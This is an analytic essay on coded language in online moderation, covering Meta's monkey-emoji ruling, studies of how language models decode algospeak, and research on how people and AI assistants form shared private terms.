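The bigger objection to a ban is that it would remove innocent posts. Going by the Board's sample, banning the monkey emoji would mostly remove videos of monkeys. It would also remove posts by Black users who are joking among themselves or showing others the abuse they have received.

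CyberWell's proposal is more selective. CyberWell asks Meta to flag and remove posts that combine certain emoji with certain keywords, such as a devil with the phrase "Synagogue of Satan". This would spare most innocent posts, since few people have another reason to combine the two. It would still catch people who quote the abuse to condemn it. It also can't work for comments that consist of one emoji, for which CyberWell recommends looking at the post above.

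A rule that describes a meaning avoids most of this. "No comparing Black people to apes" covers the word, the emoji, the banana, the film clip and whatever people use next year, because it doesn't name the ways of making the comparison. The drawback is that a reviewer or a program must judge each post, and different reviewers will judge differently. Vague rules are also unfair to users, who can't tell in advance what will get them into trouble. The Board considers this under "legality", a test borrowed from human rights law, which says that a rule should be clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it and should not give moderators unlimited discretion. It found that Meta's rule passed, largely because the policy mentions Black people and apes by name.

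Meta's combination of a public rule about meaning and an internal list of signs therefore seems about right in principle. Reviewers should use the list to find posts that need a closer look, and the rule to decide what to do with them. In May 2025, Meta failed to look closely enough. A longer list would not have helped, since the monkey emoji was already on it, and neither would a broader rule. The Board's recommendation on training data might help the classifier, but a post still has to reach somebody who understands the language and has time to read the content above it.

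A list of blocked signs makes more sense when the person who writes it also receives the comments. Instagram lets users block comments that contain words or emoji they choose. A footballer who blocks the monkey emoji under his own posts loses very little, because he knows what it nearly always means there and doesn't have to decide what it means under anyone else's.

For ambiguous posts, the Board prefers a milder response than removal. It repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta give people a chance to reconsider before or after they post. Instagram already notifies some users that it has flagged their comment and gives them the option to delete it. Responding takes an innocent user a few seconds, and Meta can send the notice without being sure what the user meant. Meta keeps records of these notices for only 30 days, so it is unknown whether the Irish commenter received one.

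## Language models as readers of coded posts (2023 to 2026)

Enforcing a rule about meaning, such as Meta's ban on comparing Black people to apes, requires someone to read and judge each post. From 2023, a platform could give this job to a large language model by putting the policy and the post in one prompt and asking whether the post breaks the policy.

### A program that receives the rule

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a method for refining moderation rules. Policy staff write a rule and label a small number of posts. GPT-4 then reads the rule and labels the same posts without seeing the staff's labels. Where the labels differ, the staff ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for the ambiguity in the rule, reword it and try again. According to OpenAI, this cuts a round of policy changes from months to hours.

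GPT-4 receives the rule itself, so labelled posts serve only to check whether the rule is clear. An older classifier never receives the rule and has to learn it from what the forbidden examples have in common.

A policy seldom defines the words that people will use to break it. Suppose a rule bans drug sales, and a post offers "snow" behind a club late at night. The model may have learned in training that "snow" can mean cocaine, because many web pages explain it. The policy may include the term in a list of definitions. Or the model may infer the meaning from the sentence, since an offer made behind a club at night is more likely to be for drugs than for frozen water. With a brand-new code word, the model can't have learned the meaning in training, and nobody can add it to the policy until a moderator discovers it. Until then, the model has to rely on the sentence and any other context it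 is given.

### GPT-4 and the words everybody had written about

In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could decode known terms. They asked it for the meaning of 69 of the 70 words and emoji that Klug and colleagues had collected in 2022, leaving out one that had no clear plain equivalent.

| Kind of wording | Example | Correct without context |
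|---|---|---|
| Respelling that isn't a word | "auti$m" for "autism" | 17 of 17 |
| Respelling that is another word | "corn" for "porn" | 3 of 5 |
| Abbreviation | "SA" for "sexual assault" | 5 of 5 |
| Emoji | A frog for "fuck" | 13 of 21 |
| Paraphrase | "unalive" for "kill" | 3 of 3 |
| Code word | "accountant" for "sex worker" | 5 of 7 |
| Similar sound | "not see" for "Nazi" | 9 of 11 |

Overall, GPT-4 got 79.4 per cent right. (The counts in the table give a slightly higher figure, apparently because of one emoji that GPT-4 would not interpret.) It took some terms too literally, reading the frog as a frog and "le dollar bean" as the Lebanese pound. When Fillies and Paschke added a sentence containing the term, GPT-4 corrected 13 of its 14 errors, raising its score to 98.5 per cent.

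The test conditions favoured GPT-4. In each prompt, Fillies and Paschke told it what kind of change to expect, such as a term that sounded like the word it replaced. They also revised the prompts until GPT-4 got more than half of each kind right, then reported results on the same terms. Because GPT-4 had been told that every term was coded, the test can't show how often it would mistake an innocent post for a coded one. They added a sentence of context only for the terms it had missed, so the test also doesn't show whether context would have turned any correct answers into wrong ones.

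The age of the terms matters more. News articles and social media posts had explained them by mid-2022, and GPT-4's training data may well have included those explanations. Fillies and Paschke raise this point and suspect that newer abbreviations, emoji and code words would be harder. They expect less trouble with respellings, which a model can decode from the letters. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could decode well-known algospeak, but rather weak evidence about how it would handle newly coined words.

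### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models built to apply written policies. Anyone can download and run them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and the content to judge, which can be a single message or a full chat. The model works through the policy in writing before giving a verdict. OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its judgements matched those of human experts.

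A moderator can read the model's written reasoning to see which part of the policy it applied. With coded posts, this helps show whether the model recognized the code or flagged the post for an unrelated reason. The reasoning isn't a reliable record, though. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

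OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few borderline examples. It says a good policy should help the model catch "subtle, coded or indirect violations". One sample verdict flags a post for comparing a protected group to animals, a comparison that Meta's classifier failed to detect in the monkey emoji. But the sample only illustrates the output format, and the guide gives no figures on coded language.

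Moderators can add a new code word to the definitions as soon as they learn it, which is much faster than retraining a classifier, but they can't keep adding words indefinitely. The guide suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model can give reasonable answers with policies of around 10,000 tokens. At ten words an entry, the published glossary of more than 300 dogwhistles would take over 3,000 words. Giving the model several policies at once also makes it somewhat less accurate.

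OpenAI had the models judge each post under several policies, and counted an answer as right only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. GPT-5, a much bigger general-purpose model, scored 43.2 per cent in its reasoning mode, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent. Accuracy on individual labels can be much higher than these scores. If there were ten policies (an invented number, since OpenAI doesn't give the real one) and errors were independent, a model that got each label right 92.6 per cent of the time would score about 46 per cent. The tests show that the gpt-oss-safeguard models can apply a policy about as well as a larger model. They show very little about whether the models understand algospeak, because none of the tests measures code words separately.

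OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Such a classifier may be the better choice for a well-known kind of violation with stable wording.

A reasoning model is too slow and expensive to read everything on a large platform. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, to review. OpenAI tunes these classifiers to miss as little as possible, but if one doesn't connect a new code word with self-harm, Safety Reasoner never receives the post. For example, if the classifiers passed on 80 per cent of coded posts and Safety Reasoner recognized 80 per cent of those, together they would catch 64 per cent, fewer than either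 would alone. Meta's system had the same weakness when it used language models to recheck posts that a classifier had already flagged.

### Eleven ways to encode a word

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models find coded wording in real posts without being told where it is. They collected 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to January 2026. They found some of the posts by searching for terms associated with algospeak and picked the rest at random.

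Two trained annotators read every post and marked any coded wording. They agreed well on whether a post contained any (0.852, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and on which words were coded (0.886). They agreed slightly less on how the code worked (0.789). All three figures are far above the 0.43 for indirect hatred in the Persian tweets, perhaps because these annotators had to decide only whether wording was coded, not whether it was hateful. After settling their disagreements, they marked 44.8 per cent of the posts as containing coded wording.

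Firoozfar and colleagues then gave three language models the same posts with different prompts. The basic prompt explained the task and gave four worked examples. Another prompt added a taxonomy of 11 kinds of coded wording, divided into 33 finer ones. The taxonomy sorts wording by how a reader gets from the form to the meaning, not by topic or the writer's reasons. The table shows how many posts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified as coded, out of those containing each kind.

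| Kind of wording | Example | Posts | Found without taxonomy | Found with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed letters | "dr*g" for "drug" | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sound | "not see" for "Nazi" | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Shortening | "DV" for "domestic violence" | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Cipher or fixed rule | "1312" for "ACAB", an anti-police slogan | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| New meaning for an existing word or sign | "accountant" for "sex worker" | 128 | 56% | 71% |
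| New word from familiar parts | "covidiot" | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Nickname for a person or company | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Euphemism or vague description | "spicy content" for pornography | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for cocaine | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Emoji or other picture | A juice box for "Jews" | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language or script | "muerte" for "death" | 10 | 40% | 80% |

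A post can contain several kinds of coded term, so GPT-5.4 may have identified a post by its respelled word and missed the code word next to it. The gap in results between respelled words and words with new meanings is still large, and it remains when the model is given the taxonomy.

### What the taxonomy added

| Model | Accuracy without taxonomy | Accuracy with taxonomy | Coded words and phrases still missed |
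|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.832 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 | 0.828 | 41% |

A program that labelled every post uncoded would have scored 0.552. The last column shows weaker performance than the accuracy figures because a post can contain several coded terms, and a model has to detect only one of them to classify the post correctly. With the taxonomy, the models still missed 34 to 41 per cent of the individual terms, even though the scoring accepted partial matches. Nearly 30 per cent of the words and phrases they marked were wrong.

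Based on the published rates, the taxonomy raised the number of coded posts GPT-5.4 found from about 540 to 692 out of 896, and the number of uncoded posts it wrongly flagged from about 74 to 110 out of 1,104. The gain outweighs the added errors in this collection, where almost half the posts are coded. If only one post in a hundred were coded, which may be closer to the share on an ordinary platform, the taxonomy would help GPT-5.4 find about 17 more coded posts among 10,000 but would add over 300 false alarms. The increase in false alarms could be smaller in practice, because Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately collected posts containing suspicious-looking terms, and ordinary uncoded posts may be easier to recognize.

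Many coded posts also break no rules, so Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using the taxonomy for initial screening and having another model or a person judge intent, context and harm. They warn against using it to enforce rules automatically.

They attribute the improvement to the taxonomy's breadth, and some of their results support this. They also tried four older taxonomies, and two of these made GPT-5.4 less accurate than no taxonomy. One was the 2014 classification of Chinese morphs. The other was based on Calhoun and Fawcett's work on TikTok, and with it GPT-5.4 identified only 32 per cent of the posts that used ciphers or fixed rules, compared with 59 per cent without a taxonomy. It got better at identifying changed letters, which that taxonomy covers. A partial taxonomy may lead the model to focus on the kinds of wording it lists and miss others.

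Another of their experiments fits this explanation badly. They removed one kind at a time from their own taxonomy and retested GPT-5.4. Removing the entry on other languages and scripts lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, a net loss of about 48 posts. But only ten posts in the whole collection contained that kind of wording, so most of the loss must have come from posts that the missing entry didn't describe. Palla and colleagues warned that small changes to a policy's text can alter decisions about the same content, and something similar may have happened here. If so, part of the gain from the full taxonomy may come from how GPT-5.4 responds to this particular prompt, which would also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only one point.

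The annotators also worked on the project that produced the taxonomy. They marked coded wording before classifying it, which limits the risk of bias, but their idea of what counts as coded may still have matched the taxonomy unusually well. To see whether the gains carried over, Firoozfar and colleagues tested the taxonomy on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that another team had collected and labelled. It helped all three models there too, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.700 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.719 to 0.807. But GPT-5.4 still found only 42 per cent of the coded reviews and DeepSeek V4 only 26 per cent. A model that does well on English TikTok captions can evidently do poorly on another language and kind of text.

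### Keeping the keyword out of the training data

For comparison, Firoozfar and colleagues trained two older kinds of classifier. One weighs the words in a post, much like the program that Magu and colleagues used on Operation Google, and the other weighs short runs of letters. If researchers split the posts at random, posts containing "seggs" would end up in both the training data and the test data. The classifier could then succeed by memorizing "seggs", and the test would not measure how well it handles respellings it hasn't seen.

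Firoozfar and colleagues instead grouped the posts by the keyword that had led them to each one. They trained each classifier on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, keeping all the posts for any one keyword on the same side. They repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. When the "seggs" posts were in the test, the classifier had not trained on any post from that search, so to the classifier "seggs" was more or less a new word. (The separation isn't perfect, because a post found by searching for "unalive" might happen to contain "seggs" as well.)

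The word-based classifier scored 0.681 and the letter-based one 0.684. These scores aren't surprising, because both classifiers had limited clues. A word that never occurs in the training data has no weight, so a word-based classifier has to rely on the surrounding text, such as hashtags and other terms that tend to appear in coded posts. A letter-based classifier may detect a digit in the middle of a word, but not a coded word with ordinary spelling, such as "accountant". Both scored above the 0.552 for labeling every post uncoded, so the remaining clues help somewhat. The letter-based classifier still missed nearly half of the coded posts.

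The Operation Google classifier scored higher, but it had trained on the same few code words that appeared in its test. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ. Firoozfar and colleagues also don't report what their classifiers would have scored on a random split, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from keeping the test keywords out of the training data.

The language models did not face this test, because nobody could remove "seggs" from GPT-5.4's training data. Although the posts were recent, many of the words were older, and some of the search terms came from earlier studies that its developers may have included in that data. The comparison between 0.843 and 0.684 is therefore between a model that probably knew much of the vocabulary and classifiers trained without it. The language models would probably do better on new words too, because they can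 use the meaning of the whole sentence. To measure how much better, researchers would have to test a model on words that came into use after its training ended, before its successor learned them.

### When a reader can follow and a detector cannot

Fillies and colleagues tried to measure understanding and detection together. They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, all of which GPT-4o had correctly recognized as false. One claimed that wearing a mask deprives the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o identified the words in each sentence that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher then altered one, two, three, four or five of those words using each of seven methods, including respelling, emoji and code words, which produced 700 altered sentences.

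Seven language models did two tasks with each sentence. For detection, they had to decide whether the sentence contained misinformation. For understanding, they had to restore the original words, and an answer counted only if it was at least 95 per cent similar to the original. As the number of altered words rose, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration method, and understanding fell significantly in 33.

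Respelled words made little difference. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still recognized over 80 per cent of the sentences when five words had digits or symbols in place of letters. Code words reduced detection the most, and it took fewer of them to reduce understanding. With one code word in a sentence, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only 40 per cent of the time, but the curve Fillies and colleagues fitted to its results implies that it still flagged over 90 per cent of such sentences.

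A model could flag a sentence without being able to decode it, because a false claim about masks often still reads like one when a word is missing. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model may also react to the odd wording. That would be a serious fault in a moderation system, because people also write odd sentences that are harmless. All 700 sentences contained misinformation, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have flagged a harmless one.

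### The curve and an invented example

Fillies and colleagues describe the share of readers who understand a text with this formula:

$$U(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(d-b)}}$$

Here $d$ is the amount of alteration, such as the number of altered words. The midpoint $b$ is the amount at which half the readers still understand, and $a$ sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Common ground between writer and readers raises $b$. The share of posts that a detector catches can follow the same kind of curve, with its own midpoint.

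Suppose a post has three altered words, and $a$ is 1.5 for everyone. For strangers with a midpoint of 1, the exponent is $1.5 \times (3-1) = 3$. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the share who understand is 1 divided by 21.1, or about 5 per cent.

| Reader | Midpoint $b$ | Result at $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1 | 5% understand |
| Insiders | 4 | 82% understand |
| Detector | 2.7 | 39% caught |

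The same three words work well among insiders but are nearly useless for reaching strangers. If understanding and detection were independent, an insider would understand the post and the detector would miss it about half the time, compared with only 3 per cent of the time for a stranger. A detector with the insiders' common ground would also have a midpoint of 4, and would catch 82 per cent of such posts.

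These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. With a midpoint of 1, the formula also implies that 18 per cent of strangers would fail to understand the unaltered sentence. The curve closely fitted the detection results for code words in all seven models, but it fitted most of the respelling results poorly, because detection and understanding hardly fell.

Even for code words, the midpoints are uncertain. The example uses a detector midpoint of 2.7, which Fillies and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini and code words in their main results. In an appendix, they give 3.7 for what appears to be the same quantity. With that midpoint, the detector would catch 74 per cent of the posts instead of 39. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they also state that about 80 per cent of the sentences with four code words escaped detection, which fits 2.7 better.

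The study used language models in place of human readers, and a model's failure to restore a word doesn't show that a person would have failed. The sentences were all in English and about COVID-19, a subject the models had probably read a great deal about. One researcher altered all the sentences, so no community had already learned what the code words meant.

The experiment also never varied common ground. Every model received each sentence without any earlier exchange that might have explained it. The claim that common ground raises $b$ is very plausible, but it comes from Clark's theory of conversation. A direct test would give some readers the conversation in which a group settled on its terms, withhold it from others, and compare how many altered words the two sets of readers understood.

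## How a person and an assistant come to share private terms (1986 to 2026)

Psychologists were testing how two people settle on a shared term, and how well outsiders understand it, long before people could talk to language models. Most of their experiments use a reference game, in which one player describes an object and another has to pick it out from a set. The objects are chosen to be hard to name, so the players have to come up with names as they play.

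### From 41 words to eight

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated pairs of Stanford students with a screen between them. Both students had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, black figures built from seven simple shapes. Some of the figures look vaguely like people. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as the director's. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs played six rounds each, with the same figures in a new order every time.

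Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". The pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures over the whole experiment.

The matcher helped settle each description. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe each reference as an offer that the other person has to accept, by saying something like "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. A matcher who isn't sure can ask for more, and the pair adjusts the description until both are content. The simplest exchange, one description followed by an okay, accounted for 18 per cent of placements in the first round and 84 per cent in the sixth. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions only if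 the listener could reply.

By the last round, the descriptions also depended much less on which other cards were left. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive card, because the matcher had fewer cards to choose from. In the sixth, they used only 0.4 fewer words with each card, because they had already settled on a name for most figures.

Other researchers have found the same pattern many times. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, cite a pair who needed 54 words for one figure in the first round, 11 in the third and four in the sixth. People also develop private terms when nobody has asked them to describe anything. Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing the puzzle video game Portal 2 for up to an hour each. The players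 invented names for unfamiliar objects and for sequences of moves, because they had to coordinate and often had no existing word.

### Conceptual pacts and overhearers

In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called these agreements conceptual pacts. People who had called a shoe "the pennyloafer" to distinguish it from other shoes often kept saying "pennyloafer" even when it was the only shoe in view and "shoe" would have done. Pacts also vary a lot from pair to pair. Brennan and Clark found that people in two separate conversations had only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for the same everyday object.

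Listeners seem to connect a pact with the person they made it with. Metzing and Brennan (2003) tested this in *When conceptual pacts are broken*. Once a speaker and a listener had settled on a name for an object, the listener was slower to find it if the same speaker switched to a different name, but not if a newcomer used a different name. Psychologists still argue about how much of this effect comes from tracking a particular partner and how much from ordinary memory for recent words.

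In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark played recordings of the tangram game to overhearers, who tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers did worse than the matcher even when they had heard every word, and those who started listening partway through did worse than those who had listened from the beginning. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, explain that a matcher can work out the meaning with the director, but an overhearer can't. The pair also stops explaining as soon as the matcher understands, whether or not anybody else does.

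A person or program that reads a transcript afterwards is in the overhearer's position. In 2025 Wang and colleagues gave transcripts of a matching game between people to language models that can also process images (LVLMs). *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models were far less accurate than the human overhearers of 1989 and did no better in later rounds. Even with access to the full dialogue history, they gained no reliable benefit from joining early. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a program can work out a pair's private terms from the transcript alone. But the models may have failed partly because they misread the pictures, which would matter less in a text-only conversation.

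### From one partner to many

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues offer an account of how a name that two people share can become a word that strangers know, in *From partners to populations* (2021), which the journal Psychological Review published in 2023. They suggest that people keep two kinds of expectation about a word, one for what a particular partner means by it and one for what people in general mean. In a model of this kind, a speaker's beliefs after talking to $K$ partners have roughly this form:

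$$P(\Phi, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K \mid D) \propto P(\Phi) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\phi_k \mid \Phi)\, P(D_k \mid \phi_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is what partner $k$ takes words to mean, $D_k$ is the speaker's experience with that partner, $D$ is the speaker's experience with all partners, and $\Phi$ is what people in general take words to mean.

Suppose a newcomer to a shared house hears one flatmate call the broken boiler "the patient". The newcomer's beliefs about that flatmate change a lot, but $\Phi$ hardly changes, because the name could be one person's quirk. If three more flatmates say "the patient", everyone in the house probably does. $\Phi$ then changes more, and the newcomer will try the name on a fifth flatmate without explaining it. This would explain why people go back to longer descriptions with a new partner, and how "unalive" became a convention among people who have never met.

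An assistant's nearest equivalent of $\Phi$ is in its weights, the numbers learned in training. Talking to a user doesn't normally change the weights, so a term the assistant shares with one user doesn't reach its other users, even if there are millions of them, unless the developer later trains a model on those conversations.

A pact can also extend to things the partners have never discussed. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, asked the partners in 151 pairs to describe 20 tangrams separately, then had them play a reference game with 10 other figures, some of which resembled the first 20. When the partners described the original 20 again, their wording had become more alike. The more closely a figure resembled one from the game, the more closely its description followed the agreed name.

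The change was small, about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Ji and colleagues also report strong evidence that the effect was larger for figures that resembled those used constantly during the game. "Strong" seems generous, since they put the probability at 94 per cent and the margin of error reaches zero. Some of the change may come from partners picking up each other's general style.

### Models that followed short names but did not make them

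In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether language models shorten their descriptions in the same way. They used five models that accept images, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Each game had four similar photographs, and the speaker described each one six times. GPT-4 acted as the listener when a model was the speaker. Models tested as listeners received descriptions that people had written for each other in an earlier experiment.

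None of the models became briefer when given only the rules of the game. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words, while the two open models mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly specific instructions. When they told the models to give only as much information as the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude wrote less but kept changing their words. The three stronger models behaved like people only after Hua and Artzi more or less spelled out the behaviour they were testing, by telling the models to shorten every description, reuse words from earlier ones, and stop changing a description once it could get no shorter.

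GPT-4 did much better as a listener. It came close to human accuracy and improved during the game. So in a chat with a model of that generation, the user was probably the one who shortened a phrase, and the assistant could understand the shorter version.

### Teaching models to be brief

Talking takes effort, which gives people a reason to shorten what they say. A model has no such reason, and training it on people's ratings tends to make its answers longer. In 2025, two projects trained models to use fewer words.

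In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had two models play reference games. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener guessed from each one. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked. If the four had 12, seven, four and two words, and only the two-word one led to a wrong guess, the speaker would learn to prefer the four-word description to the other three.

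The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its descriptions became 41 per cent shorter while its listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, the figures were 29 and 27 per cent. The model also reused its own earlier words, as people do. Training for both success and brevity was necessary. A model trained only for success wrote slightly longer descriptions as the game went on, and in tests with photographs and an AI listener, a model trained only for brevity did little better than chance.

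Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used 2,000 television scripts instead. They found places where a character describes something at length and later refers to it more briefly, and trained two small open models, Gemma and Llama, to do the same. They tested the models on a text-only game, so that difficulty with images couldn't affect the results. In the game, the speaker describes a household item, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Over six rounds, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26 per cent, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and Llama's by 14 per cent. Models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't improve.

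People shortened their descriptions to 17.3 characters, but this figure overstates how well people did. Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5 per cent of the human speakers, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it. Vaduguru and colleagues also had some human speakers who never settled on a wording. Presumably some users will talk to an assistant for weeks without forming any private terms.

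Hua and colleagues also ran a test closer to an assistant's ordinary work. They gave models 481 unfinished replies from conversations where an agent answers questions on subjects such as social security, and compared how each model and the original human agent referred to something already mentioned. GPT-4o was wordier than the human in 192 cases and more concise in 73. The trained Llama was more concise than the untrained version in 135 cases and wordier in 46.

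### People and models, each with their own kind

By 2026 there was evidence that newer models could form conventions without this training, but mostly with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pairs: two people, two copies of GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. Each pair played 50 turns with the same ten tangrams, swapping roles after every turn. Both partners saw which figure the speaker had meant and which the listener had chosen. The table compares the first ten turns with the last ten. Overlap is the share of words shared by a figure's current and previous descriptions.

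| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, and about twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

At first, the copies of GPT-5 understood each other hardly better than they understood people, so they must have learned something during the game. But they learned to repeat descriptions of nearly 60 words, which people would find exhausting.

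People and GPT-5 also described the figures in different ways. Comparisons such as "the ice skater" made up 68 per cent of descriptions in human pairs, but only 5 per cent between copies of GPT-5. Most of the copies' other descriptions listed triangles and angles, sometimes with a comparison added. People who played with GPT-5 often proposed a short name that it didn't adopt. GPT-5 was more likely to keep its wording after a success than after a failure when it played with another copy, but not when it played with a person.

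Jones and colleagues then ran a second experiment to test whether style alone explained the problem. They told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and participants correctly identified it as an AI at about the rate expected from guessing. But the mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often than human pairs, and their wording overlapped less.

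Jones and colleagues conclude that partners must interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same training, so one copy can probably use a detail that the other mentions. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it by ruling out style and didn't test it directly. Pairing GPT-5 with another company's model would help test it. If the explanation is right, two models with different training should have some of the same trouble.

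Zeng and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a harder task. The director described 12 baskets for the matcher to pick out from 16, and the two could exchange as many messages as they liked. Each pair did this four times without swapping roles. The study included 32 pairs of people, 39 mixed pairs and 18 pairs of copies of GPT-5.2.

Human pairs' accuracy rose by an average of 4 percentage points per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. Because its instructions asked for concise messages, its descriptions got shorter about as fast as people's did, but they shared fewer and fewer words with the previous round's descriptions. That may be why accuracy fell. A short name saves effort only if it stays the same, because a new one gives the matcher less information than before and no familiar words.

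The two studies disagree about models paired with themselves. In Zeng's experiment, these pairs lost about 5 points of accuracy per round, whereas Jones's pairs became almost perfect. The request for short descriptions can't fully explain the difference, because copies of GPT-5 also did very well in Jones's second experiment, where they were told to be brief. Zeng and colleagues kept the roles fixed and switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning mode, although their prompt still got it to reason before each message or move. Either choice may have contributed to the difference, as may the baskets.

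All these games use pictures that have no accepted name, which makes them a harsh test. When a user tells an assistant to call a sales report "the weather", the two don't need to interpret a picture the same way. But research on real chats points to a related weakness. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Shaikh and colleagues of logs that included conversations with chatbots. It found that language models took steps to establish a shared understanding far less often than people did, and that early failures to do so predicted later trouble. An assistant that doesn't check what a term means may use it for a long time in a slightly different sense from the user's.

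### Bringing a term back weeks later

A reference game ends within about an hour, but friends and couples use private words for years, and not only to save time. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that such words express affection, soften disagreements and exclude outsiders, and that friends who had more of them felt closer.

In *Private Etymology* (August 2026), Ueno asks how an AI companion could take part in forming private terms. Ueno presents a design and a small prototype but no data from users, and says the paper is not an empirical validation. "Private" here means that a term belongs to one pair of partners, not that it is secret.

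In Ueno's example, an AI adds a raccoon emoji to a remark about an absurd mishap that nobody could have prevented. The user later sends the emoji after a similar mishap, and it gradually comes to mean something like "it couldn't be helped, and it's nobody's fault". Ueno proposes that the system keep a record of how this happened: who first used the emoji, whether the other partner accepted it, and whether the meaning has changed since. Either partner should be able to dispute a meaning, and the user should be able to retire the term. Without a record, a model asked about the emoji's origin might give a convincing but made-up answer.

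The main safeguard is that an AI can't make a term shared simply by repeating it. In the prototype, a language model classifies what the user has just done, and an ordinary program calculates a score:

$$S = \min\Big(100,\; b + \sum_f w_f + 25m\Big)$$

The base score $b$ depends on the kind of evidence, and the bonuses $w_f$ are added for further signs of acceptance. The value of $m$ is 1 if the user has repeated the stored symbol exactly and 0 otherwise. The program saves a new symbol only if the score reaches 80. A definition from the user scores 55, plus 25 if the user also chose the symbol, for a total of 80. A suggestion from the AI that the user hasn't accepted cannot qualify, whatever its score. Ueno chose these numbers by judgement, so they are not measured probabilities.

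The prototype stores much less than the design calls for. In a demonstration, a user defines three emoji as "a toast with the cat", and the emoji later appear on the user's Apple Watch. The program records the emoji and when it saved and updated them, but leaves their meaning out of the record to protect the user's privacy. Anyone who found the record without the conversation would have no way to interpret it.

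### Where an assistant can keep a term

An assistant can get a private term from the current conversation, a stored memory or custom instructions. Each preserves different things, though the details vary by product.

| Place | Who puts the term there | How long it lasts | What a later reader is likely to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The user or the assistant, by using it | Until the conversation ends or its early messages no longer fit | The messages in which the term arose |
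| Stored memory | The assistant or its software, sometimes at the user's request | Across conversations, until somebody changes or deletes it | A short note, perhaps without the meaning |
| Custom instructions | The user | Across conversations, until the user changes them | Usually a definition in the user's own words |

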